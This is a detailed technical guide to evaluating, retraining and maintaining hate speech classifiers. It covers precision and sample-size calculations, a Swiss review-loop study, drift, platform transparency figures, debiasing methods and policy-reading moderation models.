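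Tonneau and colleagues also examined why performance varied so much between places. For each language or country, they measured how closely the targets studied in existing datasets matched the targets people actually attacked. This match correlated strongly with average precision (r = 0.76), while the amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with it (r = −0.47). The analysis covered only 12 languages and countries, so the 95% interval for the first correlation is wide, from about 0.33 to 0.93, and a correlation cannot establish the cause. The result still supports collecting examples about the groups that users attack over just collecting more examples.

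### Newer models on real posts

The models in the HateDay tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the two general-purpose language models had only 8 billion parameters each. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, published in April 2026, expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was given a definition of hate speech in its prompt but no training examples, and it reached high recall only at very low precision.

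This study defined hate speech by Twitter's own policy, which did not protect political groups, and average prevalence fell to 0.29%. At that rate, the example classifier's precision would be 10% before the loop and 32% after it. The best average precision ranged from 2% for Turkish to 31% for French. For German, Perspective scored highest, at 12%. The classifier trained on GAHD was also in the comparison, so it did no better than that under the narrower definition.

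The classifiers were more useful for choosing which tweets reviewers should read. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. These figures imply that only one in 22 of those top-scoring tweets was hateful, but reviewers would find hate among them about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

Recall and precision on news comments can depend heavily on the threshold. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet labelled 60,668 comments for toxicity. Using its own judgement of what to flag, it had 75% recall and a 23% false positive rate, which implies a precision of about 21%. With a cutoff set to flag the same share of comments as the reference labels, recall was 38% and precision was also about 38%. Reporting only one of these rates could make either setting look good.

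GPT-5.1 appears to be the most recent model with published results on a representative sample of tweets. GPT-6 Sol may do better, but Paschalides and colleagues tested it on real posts from unrepresentative datasets, in which 24% and 31% of posts were hateful. They also found that adding a dataset's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not reliably fix the errors of the models they tested. It changed up to 28% of a model's answers, but significantly improved agreement with the human labels in only 29% of comparisons and reduced it in another 29%.

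### How many labels a claim about one group needs

No published study appears to report precision for each group on live traffic before and after a loop like the one described here. Borkan and colleagues came closest, with results for each group on real comments, but they measured AUC for toxicity and selected some of the comments because they mentioned an identity. HateDay can't yet be used to measure precision for each group because its annotators recorded a target only for hateful tweets. Someone would first have to identify the group mentioned in each wrongly flagged tweet.

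Another obstacle is that samples of real traffic contain few hateful posts. HateDay's Kenyan sample has only 31. A classifier that caught 25 of them would have a recall of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 91%, and the estimate for each group would be based on even fewer posts. In the larger study, only 114 of 45,000 English tweets were hateful.

Precision is much cheaper to measure than recall because it depends only on flagged posts. A team can run the old and new classifiers on the same unlabelled traffic, keep the flagged posts that mention the group, and have people label a random sample of each classifier's flags without knowing which version flagged them. If precision rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of flags to label for each version is about

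n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The figures in the table hold if one post in 200 mentions the group, 0.7% of those posts are hateful, and recall stays at 80%.

| Precision, before and after | Flags to label per version | Posts of all kinds to score |
|---|---|---|
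| 22% and 53% | 35 | 660,000 |
| 22% and 32% | 306 | 3.5 million |
| 22% and 27% | 1,158 | 11 million |

A team can manage the labelling needed to measure even a small gain, but it also needs enough traffic. Twitter users in Kenya posted about 193,000 tweets on the day of the HateDay sample. At that rate, collecting enough flags would take about three and a half days for the largest gain in the table and 58 days for the smallest.

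Testing many groups requires more labels per group. If 20 groups are tested at the 5% significance threshold and none has really changed, about one will still show a "significant" change by chance. Dividing the threshold by 20 guards against this but raises the number of labels needed per group from 306 to about 580.

The team also has to check that recall for the same group did not fall as precision rose. Recall is the number of hateful posts flagged divided by the number that exist. The number that exist is the same for both versions, so the team can compare recall by counting the hateful posts each version flags, without finding every hateful post.

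The most informative posts to label are those that only one version flags. Suppose 100,000 posts mention the group, recall falls from 80% to 70%, and the new version flags nothing that the old one did not. The old version then flags about 1,560 posts that the new one does not, 70 of them hateful. Labelling a random 306 of these would typically put the number of newly missed hateful posts between 34 and 106, enough to show that recall had fallen. Labelling the same number from each version's full set of flags would put the ratio of new recall to old between 0.69 and 1.11, a range that includes no change.

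## Keeping the loop running after launch

A classifier can get worse after launch without anyone changing it, because users take up new topics and new insults. Kotarcic, Hangartner and colleagues ran a review loop in Switzerland for 12 months and kept measuring the classifier's performance after launch (*Human-in-the-Loop Hate Speech Classification in a Multilingual Context*, 2022).

### A year of reviews in Switzerland

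The project served several news outlets and an organisation that campaigns against online hate. They needed a classifier for German, Swiss German and French. The texts were comments from online newspapers, including some that moderators had deleted, and tweets from politically interested users. Nineteen students and a group of volunteers labelled about 422,000 different texts.

The definition of hate speech was broad, covering attacks on people's politics, social status or appearance as well as attacks on protected groups. Reviewers labelled insults with no recognisable target group "toxic", and most of the experiments counted these as hateful too.

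During the first two waves of labelling, which lasted nine weeks each, the loop ran weekly:

1. The team retrained the classifier and scored new comments or tweets.
2. Reviewers read the flagged texts with the highest scores, confirmed or rejected each flag, and marked the groups under attack.
3. A team member checked the labels.
4. The team added equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts to the training data.

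Most texts had only one reviewer. On those that several people labelled, alpha was 0.3 to 0.4.

The fourth step left out most of the hard negatives. In the first week, reviewers read 22,800 comments and confirmed 934 as hateful or toxic, so an equal mix could include only 934 of the 21,866 negatives. Over the whole project, about 99,000 of 323,000 negatives went into the data. The researchers tried other ratios and got their best results with an equal mix, but a team that must drop negatives could at least keep the ones with the highest scores.

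The table shows results for Naive Bayes, a simple model based on word counts, and mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. F1 is averaged over both classes and weighted by class size, which makes it equal to macro F1 on balanced data.

| Stage | Texts in the balanced data | Naive Bayes F1 | mBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, week 1 | 2,300 | 62.2 | too few texts |
| Wave 1, week 6 | 14,500 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
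| Wave 1, week 9 | 37,300 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Wave 2, week 2 | 47,600 | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| Wave 2, week 7 | 102,500 | 75.4 | 79.2 |
| Wave 4 | 144,600 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
| Wave 5, last weeks | 197,400 | 68.6 | 80.5 |

mBERT gained about five points in all, but only three after the data had reached 47,600 texts. Even these gains are uncertain, because the team tested each version on a random fifth of the data collected so far. The test therefore changed with every round, and a higher score could mean that the newer texts were easier. Reviewers did see a clear benefit when mBERT replaced the simpler model. The share of flagged comments that they confirmed rose from 5% in week 5 to 15% in week 7.

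### What a score meant after launch

After launch, reviewers read 33,822 tweets from the whole range of scores above 0.5.

| Score | Tweets reviewed | Share hateful or toxic | Negatives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 3,995 | 90% | 394 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 7,717 | 71% | 2,259 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 7,952 | 53% | 3,755 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 7,951 | 41% | 4,677 |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 6,207 | 31% | 4,310 |

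These shares include 3,937 toxic tweets. Without them, hate speech made up 43% of the sample rather than 54%.

Kotarcic and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.90, and no lower than 0.85. That makes sense for users who want few false alarms, but a threshold of 0.90 would have excluded 80% of the tweets that reviewers confirmed in this sample.

The scores were also too high. Of the tweets that scored around 0.75, only 53% were hateful or toxic. In each of the three lowest bands, the true odds were about 2.7 times lower than the score implied. Training on an artificial mix of half hateful and half non-hateful posts would produce this kind of error, because hate is far less common in real posts. A team can correct for it by using reviewed posts to choose a new threshold after every retraining.

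### Near misses as negatives

Toxic posts that attack no group are easy for a classifier to mistake for hate speech, and the project tested three ways to treat them. F1 was 79.2 when toxic posts were counted as hateful, 79.8 when they were left out, and 71.8 when they were added as negatives. The first test also included tweets, while the other two used only comments. The team launched the version that left out toxic posts, after a manual comparison showed that it picked up more real hate speech and fewer mere insults.

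The result may be weaker evidence against using near misses as negatives than it seems, because the test labels appear to have changed along with the training labels. The paper describes a random split of each dataset and mentions no fixed test set. If the test labels did change, the second classifier was tested on no toxic comments, while the third was tested on distinguishing them from hate speech.

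That difference alone could account for the drop. Suppose half the comments in a test are hateful and half are harmless, and a classifier gets 80% of each half right. If toxic comments replace a quarter of the harmless ones, and the classifier flags 80% of the toxic comments as hateful, its false positive rate rises from 20% to 35% and its accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%. The published accuracies are 79.9% and 71.9%. The final collection has about 12,500 toxic comments and 50,200 hateful ones, so toxic comments would make up roughly a quarter of the non-hateful half if all of them were included. If fewer were included, the change of test would explain less of the drop.

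A fair comparison would test all three classifiers on the same set of comments, with toxic comments counted as harmless. Until someone does that, the Swiss result is only weak evidence against including near misses. The many offensive but not hateful tweets near the top of the HateDay rankings are a reason to include near misses.

### Drift

Kotarcic and colleagues measured drift, the loss of accuracy as language and topics change, by training classifiers on comments up to a certain date and testing them on later ones.

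| Training comments end | Later test comments | F1, same period | F1, later comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | July 2019 to July 2021 | 74.5 | 51.5 |
| December 2019 | January 2020 to July 2021 | 79.5 | 60.0 |
| June 2020 | July 2020 to July 2021 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| December 2020 | January to July 2021 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| June 2021 | July 2021 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| July 2021 | January to March 2022 | 79.8 | 65.5 |

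The researchers stress the last row, a fall of 14.3 points on comments from about six months later. A change of platform lowered the score by about as much. A classifier trained on one newspaper's comments scored 79.6 on those comments and 65.4 on tweets.

However, performance did not decline steadily with time. The classifier trained up to June 2020 performed almost as well over the following 13 months, while the one trained up to December 2019 did badly. The pandemic began between those two dates, and the project's definition included attacks related to Covid-19, so a sudden change in subject may have mattered more than the amount of time that passed.

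Part of the fall in 2022 may also come from the choice of test comments, because the tests after launch used only comments that the system had already flagged. Every harmless comment in such a test is one the system had wrongly flagged, so a lower score is likely even without drift. Accuracy fell less than F1 did, from 79.9% to 71.5%.

Reviewers' standards can also drift. The Swiss students reported that they became desensitised to hateful comments and would have labelled some texts differently on a second reading. A team can check for this by adding a few previously labelled posts to each new batch and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

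### What reviewers of flagged posts never see

The Swiss system shows posts to moderators and volunteers in order of score and uses their decisions in the next retraining. Many loops work this way because it uses reviewers' time well. But hate speech that the classifier misses never reaches a reviewer, so it is missing from both the training data and the error figures.

Some Swiss commenters refer to men from the Balkans by mentioning gym shorts or a leased BMW. A classifier that has not been trained on examples of this usage is unlikely to flag it.

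Suppose a stream has 100,000 posts a month, 1,000 of them hateful, and the classifier launches with the same error rates as in the earlier examples. After six months of retraining, its false positives have fallen from 1,980 to 500 a month, but 400 of the 1,000 hateful posts now use a new coded term. The classifier still catches 80% of the other 600 hateful posts but only 5% of those that use the new term.

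| | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,980 | 500 |
| Precision | 29% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Hateful posts not flagged | 200 of 97,220 | 500 of 99,000 |

Reviewers who read only flagged posts conclude that the loop is working because they see precision rise from 29% to 50% but cannot see missed hateful posts rise from 200 to 500. The fall in flagged hateful posts is a hint, but that number would also fall if users posted less hate.

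The Swiss results include a real example of a score that is meaningless because it was measured on flagged posts. On comments from one newspaper, the classifier reached an F1 of 94.1, far above its usual level, which Kotarcic and colleagues attribute to clearer cases of hate speech. But about 96% of the reviewed comments from that newspaper were hateful or toxic. A classifier that labeled every one of them hateful would get exactly the published figures, with a weighted precision of 92.2, a recall of 96.0 and an F1 of 94.1.

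The remedy is to have people read a small random sample of unflagged posts. In the example, the share of hateful posts among them rises from 0.21% to 0.51%. A team would need about 6,200 reviews in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, or about 240 a week for six months. Reviewers could notice the problem much earlier, because after four weeks with the share at 0.51%, they would have found about five missed hateful posts, three or four of them containing the same unfamiliar term. The team could then search for that term, label the results and add both hateful and harmless uses to the training data.

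In one check during the first wave, Kotarcic and colleagues had reviewers read 15,000 unflagged comments, chosen from those where the classifier was least sure. The reviewers found 128 hateful or toxic comments, which is under 1%, but on a large stream even 1% of unflagged posts can outnumber the hateful posts that the classifier catches. Reading more flagged posts is no substitute for checking unflagged ones, because on Twitter reviewers who read the top-scoring 1% of posts would see only 20% to 40% of the hate.

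### When to retrain

Kotarcic and colleagues suggest retraining after a set time or once enough new labels have come in, and sooner when language changes abruptly. They expect a classifier to need fewer new texts and less frequent retraining after launch than during development. The drift table supports a flexible schedule, because yearly updates would have been enough from mid-2020 but far too slow in 2019. A monthly test on newly sampled posts would show a team whether yearly retraining is enough.

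Computing demands also limit the retraining schedule. Each training run in the Swiss project took about eight hours on 16 graphics processors, and the researchers sometimes waited as long as a week for the university's computers. They worry that their partners may not have the equipment to maintain the classifier alone.

A retrained classifier can be worse than the old one, so a team should test both on the same recent posts before switching. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a similar check. New moderation technology at first only logs what it would have done, and people check those decisions against current content before the full launch. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by algorithms and reviewers.

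### Meta's figures on mistaken removals

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes. By August, the company had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Much of the drop in mistakes could come from removing less content. If a platform halves its removals and its precision stays the same, it also halves its wrongful removals. Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in early 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

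Precision is therefore more informative, and Meta began publishing it in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The next update, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), reports a steady rate of mistakes except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled false positives. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

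These figures cover all policies together, including spam and nudity. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes prevalence, removals, appeals and restored posts, but no separate precision figure. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision from samples of content it has acted on, so missed hate speech does not affect the estimate.

Prevalence, which Meta also estimates from labelled samples, can reveal missed content. Meta reported no notable change in the prevalence of hateful conduct in late 2025 or the first half of 2026. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate depends on how people label the samples. In 2025, changes to reviewer training largely caused an apparent rise in bullying on Facebook. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. People still need to label part of the sample, because the estimate will omit any coded phrases that both the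 measuring model and the enforcing model miss.

Meta is also moving enforcement to newer AI models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that a model will take over only after it has consistently beaten the existing systems in tests. The early results it gives are for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, not hate speech. Social Media Today reported that Meta's moderation staff for the European Union fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 during 2026.

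### Error rates in European reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A common template for these reports took effect for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results from eight large platforms. The figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of violation.

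They also imply how common violating posts were in each platform's test. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and s for the share of test posts that break the rules. Missed posts make up s(1 − R) of the test, and wrongly flagged posts make up sR(1 − P)/P. Together these are all the errors, 1 − A, so

s = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
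|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

In TikTok's set of posts, 96% break the rules, so it cannot be a random sample of what users upload. It probably consists mostly of posts that TikTok had already picked out, and recall on such posts leaves out violations that nobody found. TikTok's recall of 94% therefore does not show that it misses less than Facebook, whose recall is 52%. Snapchat's three figures cannot describe the same set of posts, perhaps because they are averages over countries. YouTube's recall is so low that it probably reflects a different way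 of counting.

Changes in method can also look like changes in performance. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. Its figure for the second half, under the common template, was 91.8%.

Before the template, Meta reported the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. Every language was above the overall rate, probably because that rate also includes the huge number of fake accounts that Meta removes automatically. A team that tracks only an overall error rate could miss a classifier that works badly in Italian.

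### Appeals as training data

Meta's European report also shows how many hard negatives can come from appeals. Facebook removed 923,388 posts for hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025, about half of them automatically. Users filed 197,216 complaints about such removals, and Meta restored 22,804 posts.

So about 12% of complaints succeeded, compared with 35% for all ordinary posts. The earlier worked example assumed that users were right in 40% of appeals, but at Facebook's rate, 100 appeals would yield about 12 hard negatives instead of 40. Some rejected complaints may also have been justified, since half of all decisions on complaints took less than an hour.

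Appeals correct only some mistakes. If 10% of the hateful conduct removals were wrong, which is close to Meta's global error rate for all policies, then about 92,000 removals were wrong, and Meta reversed only a quarter of them after complaints.

Meta says that it trains its models on reviewers' labels and that its engineers investigate unusual numbers of appeals or reversals, for example by sending a sample of a model's recent decisions to people for labelling. In the report, Meta does not specify whether successful appeals go straight into the training data. If they do, a second person should read them first, as with any other negative.

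Complaints from people who report posts reveal the opposite error, posts wrongly left up. Facebook removed 190,252 posts, across all policies, only after someone objected to its first decision to leave them up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent service, also accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026), and found that platforms often failed to enforce their own hate speech rules. These disputes can supply examples of hate speech that platforms missed, but they can't be used to estimate how often platforms miss it, because people choose which cases to bring.

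### The end of Perspective

Teams that rely on someone else's classifier must also plan for maintenance problems they don't control, since the owner can change it or shut it down. Perspective API, for example, is still running in early December 2026 but closes at the end of the month. Google stopped taking new access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google updated Perspective's model without version numbers or public notice. Someone who used it to track hate speech over several years could therefore mistake the effect of an update for a change in what people posted.

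Before Perspective closes, a team that uses it should score its fixed test posts one last time and save the results, so that it can compare any replacement on the same posts. The team should not reuse its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 from another classifier may correspond to a very different share of hateful posts. It has to review a new sample to measure that share.

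## Choosing between more examples and other remedies

Before buying another batch of negatives, a team can check whether adding more still helps. It trains one classifier on half of its negatives and another on all of them, sets their thresholds to give the same recall, and compares their false positive rates on the fixed test posts. If the second half made no difference, more examples of the same kind probably won't either. The alternatives are a higher threshold, a different training objective, corrected labels, or a model that takes a written policy as input.

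### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold takes a minute and requires no new data. The table shows the effect on the invented classifier for 10,000 posts, with scores divided as in the 1,000-review example.

| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 198 | 29% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 62 | 98 | 39% | 62% | 1.0% |
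| 0.9 | 35 | 35 | 50% | 35% | 0.35% |

A batch of negatives is worth paying for only if retraining on it beats these figures. If retraining also gives 62% recall at a 1% false positive rate, the team could have had the same result for free by raising the threshold. The trade-off can be just as steep with real data. Among the Swiss tweets that reviewers read after launch, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would have increased the share they confirmed from 54% to 77%, but would also have dropped half of the confirmed tweets.

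Raising the threshold works well when most wrongly flagged posts score just above the current threshold and don't involve any particular group. If the classifier scores one group's harmless posts too high, raising the threshold is a poor remedy because it lowers recall for hate against every group. The eleven-post example used to explain AUC shows this problem.

Raising the threshold isn't possible with some language models. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, GPT-5.1 returned labels without the scores that a threshold requires.

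### Making identity terms count for less

Kennedy and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. They first needed a measure of how much a word contributes to the hate score. Their method replaces the words around it with alternatives from a language model, compares the score with the word present and with it masked, and averages the difference over many such replacements. Call the result φ(w). Training then minimises

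ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

where the sum covers every listed identity term in the post and α sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can reduce the penalty only by giving those terms less influence on their own, so it has to fit the labels using other words. It still sees the terms, and can learn that one is hateful in a particular combination.

The researchers listed 25 terms and trained BERT on posts from Gab. They compared the penalty with deleting the terms from every text. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with precision and recall measured on Gab posts and the false positive rate on *New York Times* articles.

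| Training method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 67% | 22% |
| Terms deleted | 68% | 60% | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70% | 69% | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64% | 69% | 10% |

Deleting the terms lowered recall by seven points, while the penalty didn't lower it at all. One-sided newspaper negatives did lower recall in the German experiment, though that experiment used different models and tests.

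On Gab itself, these rates imply that the strong penalty led to about a third more wrong flags than ordinary training. A team that looked only at the news articles would have missed this, because false positives there halved. The weak penalty avoided the problem, but its gain on news was about as large as the typical variation between runs. With training data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, there was less to correct, and the strong penalty lowered the false positive rate on news from 8% to 5%. F1 barely changed.

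The penalty is a sensible first attempt for a team that knows which terms cause errors and has no budget for reviewers. It doesn't help with words missing from the list, such as "football" in the sexism dataset, and it helps little with counter-speech, where the quoted insult raises the score. Kennedy and colleagues did not compare the penalty with adding negative examples, so it is unclear which would have removed more errors.

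### Automatic debiasing and relabelling

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested methods that need no list of harmless examples. They used 86,000 tweets, counted abusive and hateful ones as toxic, and trained RoBERTa in several ways.

One method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only trigger words, including swear words, slurs and group names. The simple model accounts for what those words can predict, which encourages the classifier to learn from the rest of the text. The researchers then discard the simple model. Another method, DataMaps, tracks the classifier's confidence in each correct label during training. Keeping only the hardest third of the training examples leaves the harmless tweets that the classifier tends to flag and the toxic ones it tends to miss.

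The researchers also tried correcting labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into what the paper calls white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect. Those 954 tweets made up about 1% of the whole dataset.

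| Training method | F1, toxic class | False positive rate, tweets naming a minority group | False positive rate, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Trigger-word model | 86.9 | 11.2% | not tested |
| Hardest third of the data | 92.6 | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | not tested | 12.7% |

The trigger-word model reduced false positives on tweets with swear words from 65% to 45%, but it did not help with neutral group names and lowered F1 by five points. Training on the hardest third of the examples helped with group names and dialect without lowering F1, so a team with a large labelled dataset can try it before collecting more examples.

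Correcting the training labels reduced bias against the dialect the most. On a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race, it cut the share of tweets flagged from 12.6% to 10.6% for African American authors and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white authors. Training on only the hardest third of the examples left this gap almost unchanged. Some of the small loss in F1 may not be real, because the test labels contain the same kind of mistake that the researchers corrected in the training labels.

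Correcting a label can help more than adding a new example. In the toy example, "gay" appears in 200 training texts labeled hateful and 100 labeled harmless. If 50 of the 200 are harmless, correcting their labels brings the hateful share to 150 in 300, or 50%. Reaching 50% by adding negatives would take 100 new examples and leave the 50 wrong labels in place.

Zhou and colleagues warn against using their automatic translation in practice. They agreed with only 84% of the changes in a sample of 50 and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect. A team can have such speakers recheck 200 training posts labelled hateful before paying for new ones.

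### Models that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns what counts as hate speech only from labelled examples, so a change in policy requires new labels and retraining. A policy-reading model takes both the policy and the post as input and classifies whether the post violates the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models of this kind, which write out their reasoning before giving a classification.

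Zentropi, a company that makes content-labelling tools, trained a smaller model to do this without written reasoning. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe the training method in *CoPE*. They wrote contradictory policies, some banning far more than others, and labelled the same posts under each. A post could be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another, so the model could label both correctly only by using the policy text.

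*CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi's model card for the May 2026 version of CoPE, compares models on hate speech policies and posts that CoPE was not trained on.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| CoPE-B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CoPE-A (2025 version) | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| LlamaGuard 4, with fixed categories | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

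The company ran these tests itself, and language models helped produce the labels. CoPE-A had scored 0.91 in the company's 2025 test, so the choice of posts and policies affects scores about as much as the choice of model.

A policy that departs from the usual meaning of a term is harder for general models to apply. Chakrabarti and colleagues define toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. On toxicity in the 2026 test, GPT-5.4 caught every violation but had a precision of only 0.41, compared with 0.76 for CoPE-B. GPT-5.4 may have applied a broader definition of toxicity than the policy's.

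OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines. If the invented classifier were the first stage, only 278 of every 10,000 posts would reach the second. Improving that classifier with more negatives would reduce the number.

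### Harmless mentions and the wording of the policy

A classifier with a good overall score can still wrongly flag many posts that mention a group. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the official definitions from HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. Of 137 non-hateful posts that mentioned a group, the model labelled 56 (41%) as hate speech. Some of these posts were offensive, so 41% is not the error rate for innocent mentions.

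Badhe and Tiwari then used 480 labelled posts to write ten supplementary rules. A larger model proposed rules from the errors, and the researchers tracked which mistakes each rule fixed and which correct decisions it made wrong. At each step, the small model first checks exceptions, such as a general insult that attacks no group, and then the rules for violations. Each rule also includes conditions under which it should not be applied. Wrong flags fell from 56 to 23, or 17%, and F1 for hate speech rose from 72 to 77. The rules corrected 79 wrong decisions but made 37 correct ones wrong.

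The improvement varied by group. Wrong flags fell from 14% to 0% for posts about women and from 61% to 35% for posts about Black people. When a different large model wrote the rules, the rate for posts about Black people stayed at 61%. On a second dataset, where the main problem was missed hate, the method added more rules for violations, and wrong flags rose from 2 to 5 of 27 posts. That difference could be chance, but it is a reason to test each new set of rules for both wrong flags and missed hate.

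Suppose this small model checks the 278 posts that the invented classifier flags, and confirms 90% of the hateful ones. If it also wrongly confirms 41% of the harmless ones, precision rises from 29% to 47%. If it wrongly confirms only 17% of them, precision rises to 68%. Recall would be 72% in both cases. The 480 labelled posts would therefore be worth collecting, even without retraining the classifier on them.

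Policy wording needs testing too. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that punctuation, layout and file format changed a model's accuracy, and that more detailed policies worked better on average. Chakrabarti and colleagues look for ambiguous wording as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning.
2. A labelling system applies both versions to the same posts.
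3. People review the posts on which the two versions disagree, and revise the policy.
4. The team repeats this until F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

This saves a lot of labelling, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the system makes with both versions, such as treating every quoted slur as an attack. To find such mistakes, the team needs posts that people have labelled under its own policy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues point out in *HateModerate* that existing datasets cannot show whether a detector follows a particular platform's rules, because rules differ between platforms.

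The test posts should cover every protected group. Wang and Song found that two of their four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Adding a definition that names sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The same definition left out immigrants, and one model then stopped classifying attacks on immigrants as hate speech.

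*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing labelled posts as precedents that the system consults, and changing their labels when the policy changes. This avoids retraining, but people still have to supply and update the precedents.

### Errors that more examples cannot fix

Some posts have no correct label without their context. The comment "Send them all back" is harmless under a video about faulty phones but may be hate speech under one about refugees. If 60 of 100 comments with this text are hateful, a classifier that is given only the text will mislabel at least 40, however many examples it is trained on. Zhou and colleagues describe a real tweet that told someone to stay out of Black people's mentions and included a link that annotators could open but the model could not. The remedy is to give the model the thread, the linked page or a transcript of the video. When that is impossible, a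 person who can see that context should decide.

In other cases, readers have all the available context and still disagree, as when someone greets a friend in a tweet with a reclaimed slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts with such slurs. The systems agreed little with the majority view of annotators from the community, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 for the three slurs together. The test was somewhat unfair, because the annotators had to assume that the person posting belonged to the group the slur targets, while several of the systems only judged whether a text was harmful. The annotators also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any model can do.

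A clearer policy helped less than the F1 scores suggest. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average violation score also fell for derogatory posts, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang see this as a general downward shift, similar to raising the threshold, though the larger drop for reclaimed posts may mean the model got slightly better at telling the two apart. A platform has to decide how to treat disputed posts and can then write that decision into its policy. Adding these posts as negatives before it has decided only teaches the classifier one side of the dispute.

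When a platform changes its definition of hate speech, some old labels become wrong. If it starts to protect political groups, a post calling one party's voters vermin changes from a negative example to hate speech, and the team has to relabel such posts in both the training data and the test set.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested whether a prompt can impose a new definition. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, judged 500 tweets without a policy and allowed 127 of them. It then reversed 48% of those decisions when given a stricter policy that bans slurs and offensive language. After training on 1,500 examples labelled under the stricter policy, it reversed only 21%. The researchers interpret this as greater resistance to the new policy.

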